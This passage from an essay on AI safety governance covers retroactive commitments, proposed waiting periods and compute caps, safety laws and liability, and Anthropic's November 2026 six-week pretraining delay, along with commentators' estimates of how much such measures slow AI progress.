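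A company could also make its commitments retroactive. It would release a model after quick tests and promise to add safeguards or withdraw the model if slower studies later found it dangerous. This would suit slow laboratory trials, unless the model's weights had been published. Anthropic's policy includes a much weaker version. In its reports, Anthropic must consider whether certain past decisions to use models inside the company still look reasonable in light of new information, but it does not have to reverse them.

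Finally, governments could limit the speed of AI development. Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

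Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants it longer. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. A cap does not depend on a disputed test of what a model can do. But it would also slow harmless research, and governments would have to accept that slowdown before they knew how dangerous the models were.

### Laws and liability

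Some governments have turned the practice of publishing safety policies into law. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, leading developers are expected to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund say that California also requires quarterly risk reports and that the European code calls for similar ones. Anthropic addresses these requirements in separate documents, so its voluntary policy can differ from its legal obligations.

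In 2024 Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to base rules on tested if-then commitments in about two years. The laws arrived roughly on that schedule, but they lacked the most demanding part of his design. In early 2026 he judged that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the United States go further. Its outline for a law includes risk assessments, outside testing, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and independent evaluators who work inside companies with much the same access as employees. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of measuring risk is still weak.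 A regulator would also face the zone of ambiguity, but it would not lose sales by deciding that a model was dangerous.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they obeyed the safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and both think that liability is not enough on its own. Liability makes a company bear more of the possible loss, which strengthens the financial case for safeguards. But no company can pay for a loss larger than everything it owns, so liability is least effective against the catastrophes that if-then commitments are supposed to prevent.

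### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. He would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

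The decision resembles an if-then commitment with a simpler trigger, the start of a training run. Anthropic decided that it needed a higher standard of security and alignment before training the next generation of models, and it had not yet met that standard. It did not have to prove that any model had crossed a threshold. It is easier to establish whether a company has begun a training run than whether a model could help a novice build a weapon.

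The six-week delay is evidence that a company may slow down without a binding promise, but only weak evidence that companies will do so when they have a lot to lose. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length, because other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

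Anthropic also announced, as an experiment, that it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve its successors. This wait is shorter, but Lifland expects it to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up throughout a period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this is still far too little. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks they need to stop the car, while Amodei is offering to slow it from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85.

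These estimates measure lost speed, but Anthropic's stated aim was better protection, so the six weeks could be well spent even if they hardly postponed the next model's abilities. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a different doubt, that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The evaluators now working inside the company may be able to check this. If Anthropic also published the standard that the next model had to meet, outsiders could judge in January whether the delay had achieved its purpose.
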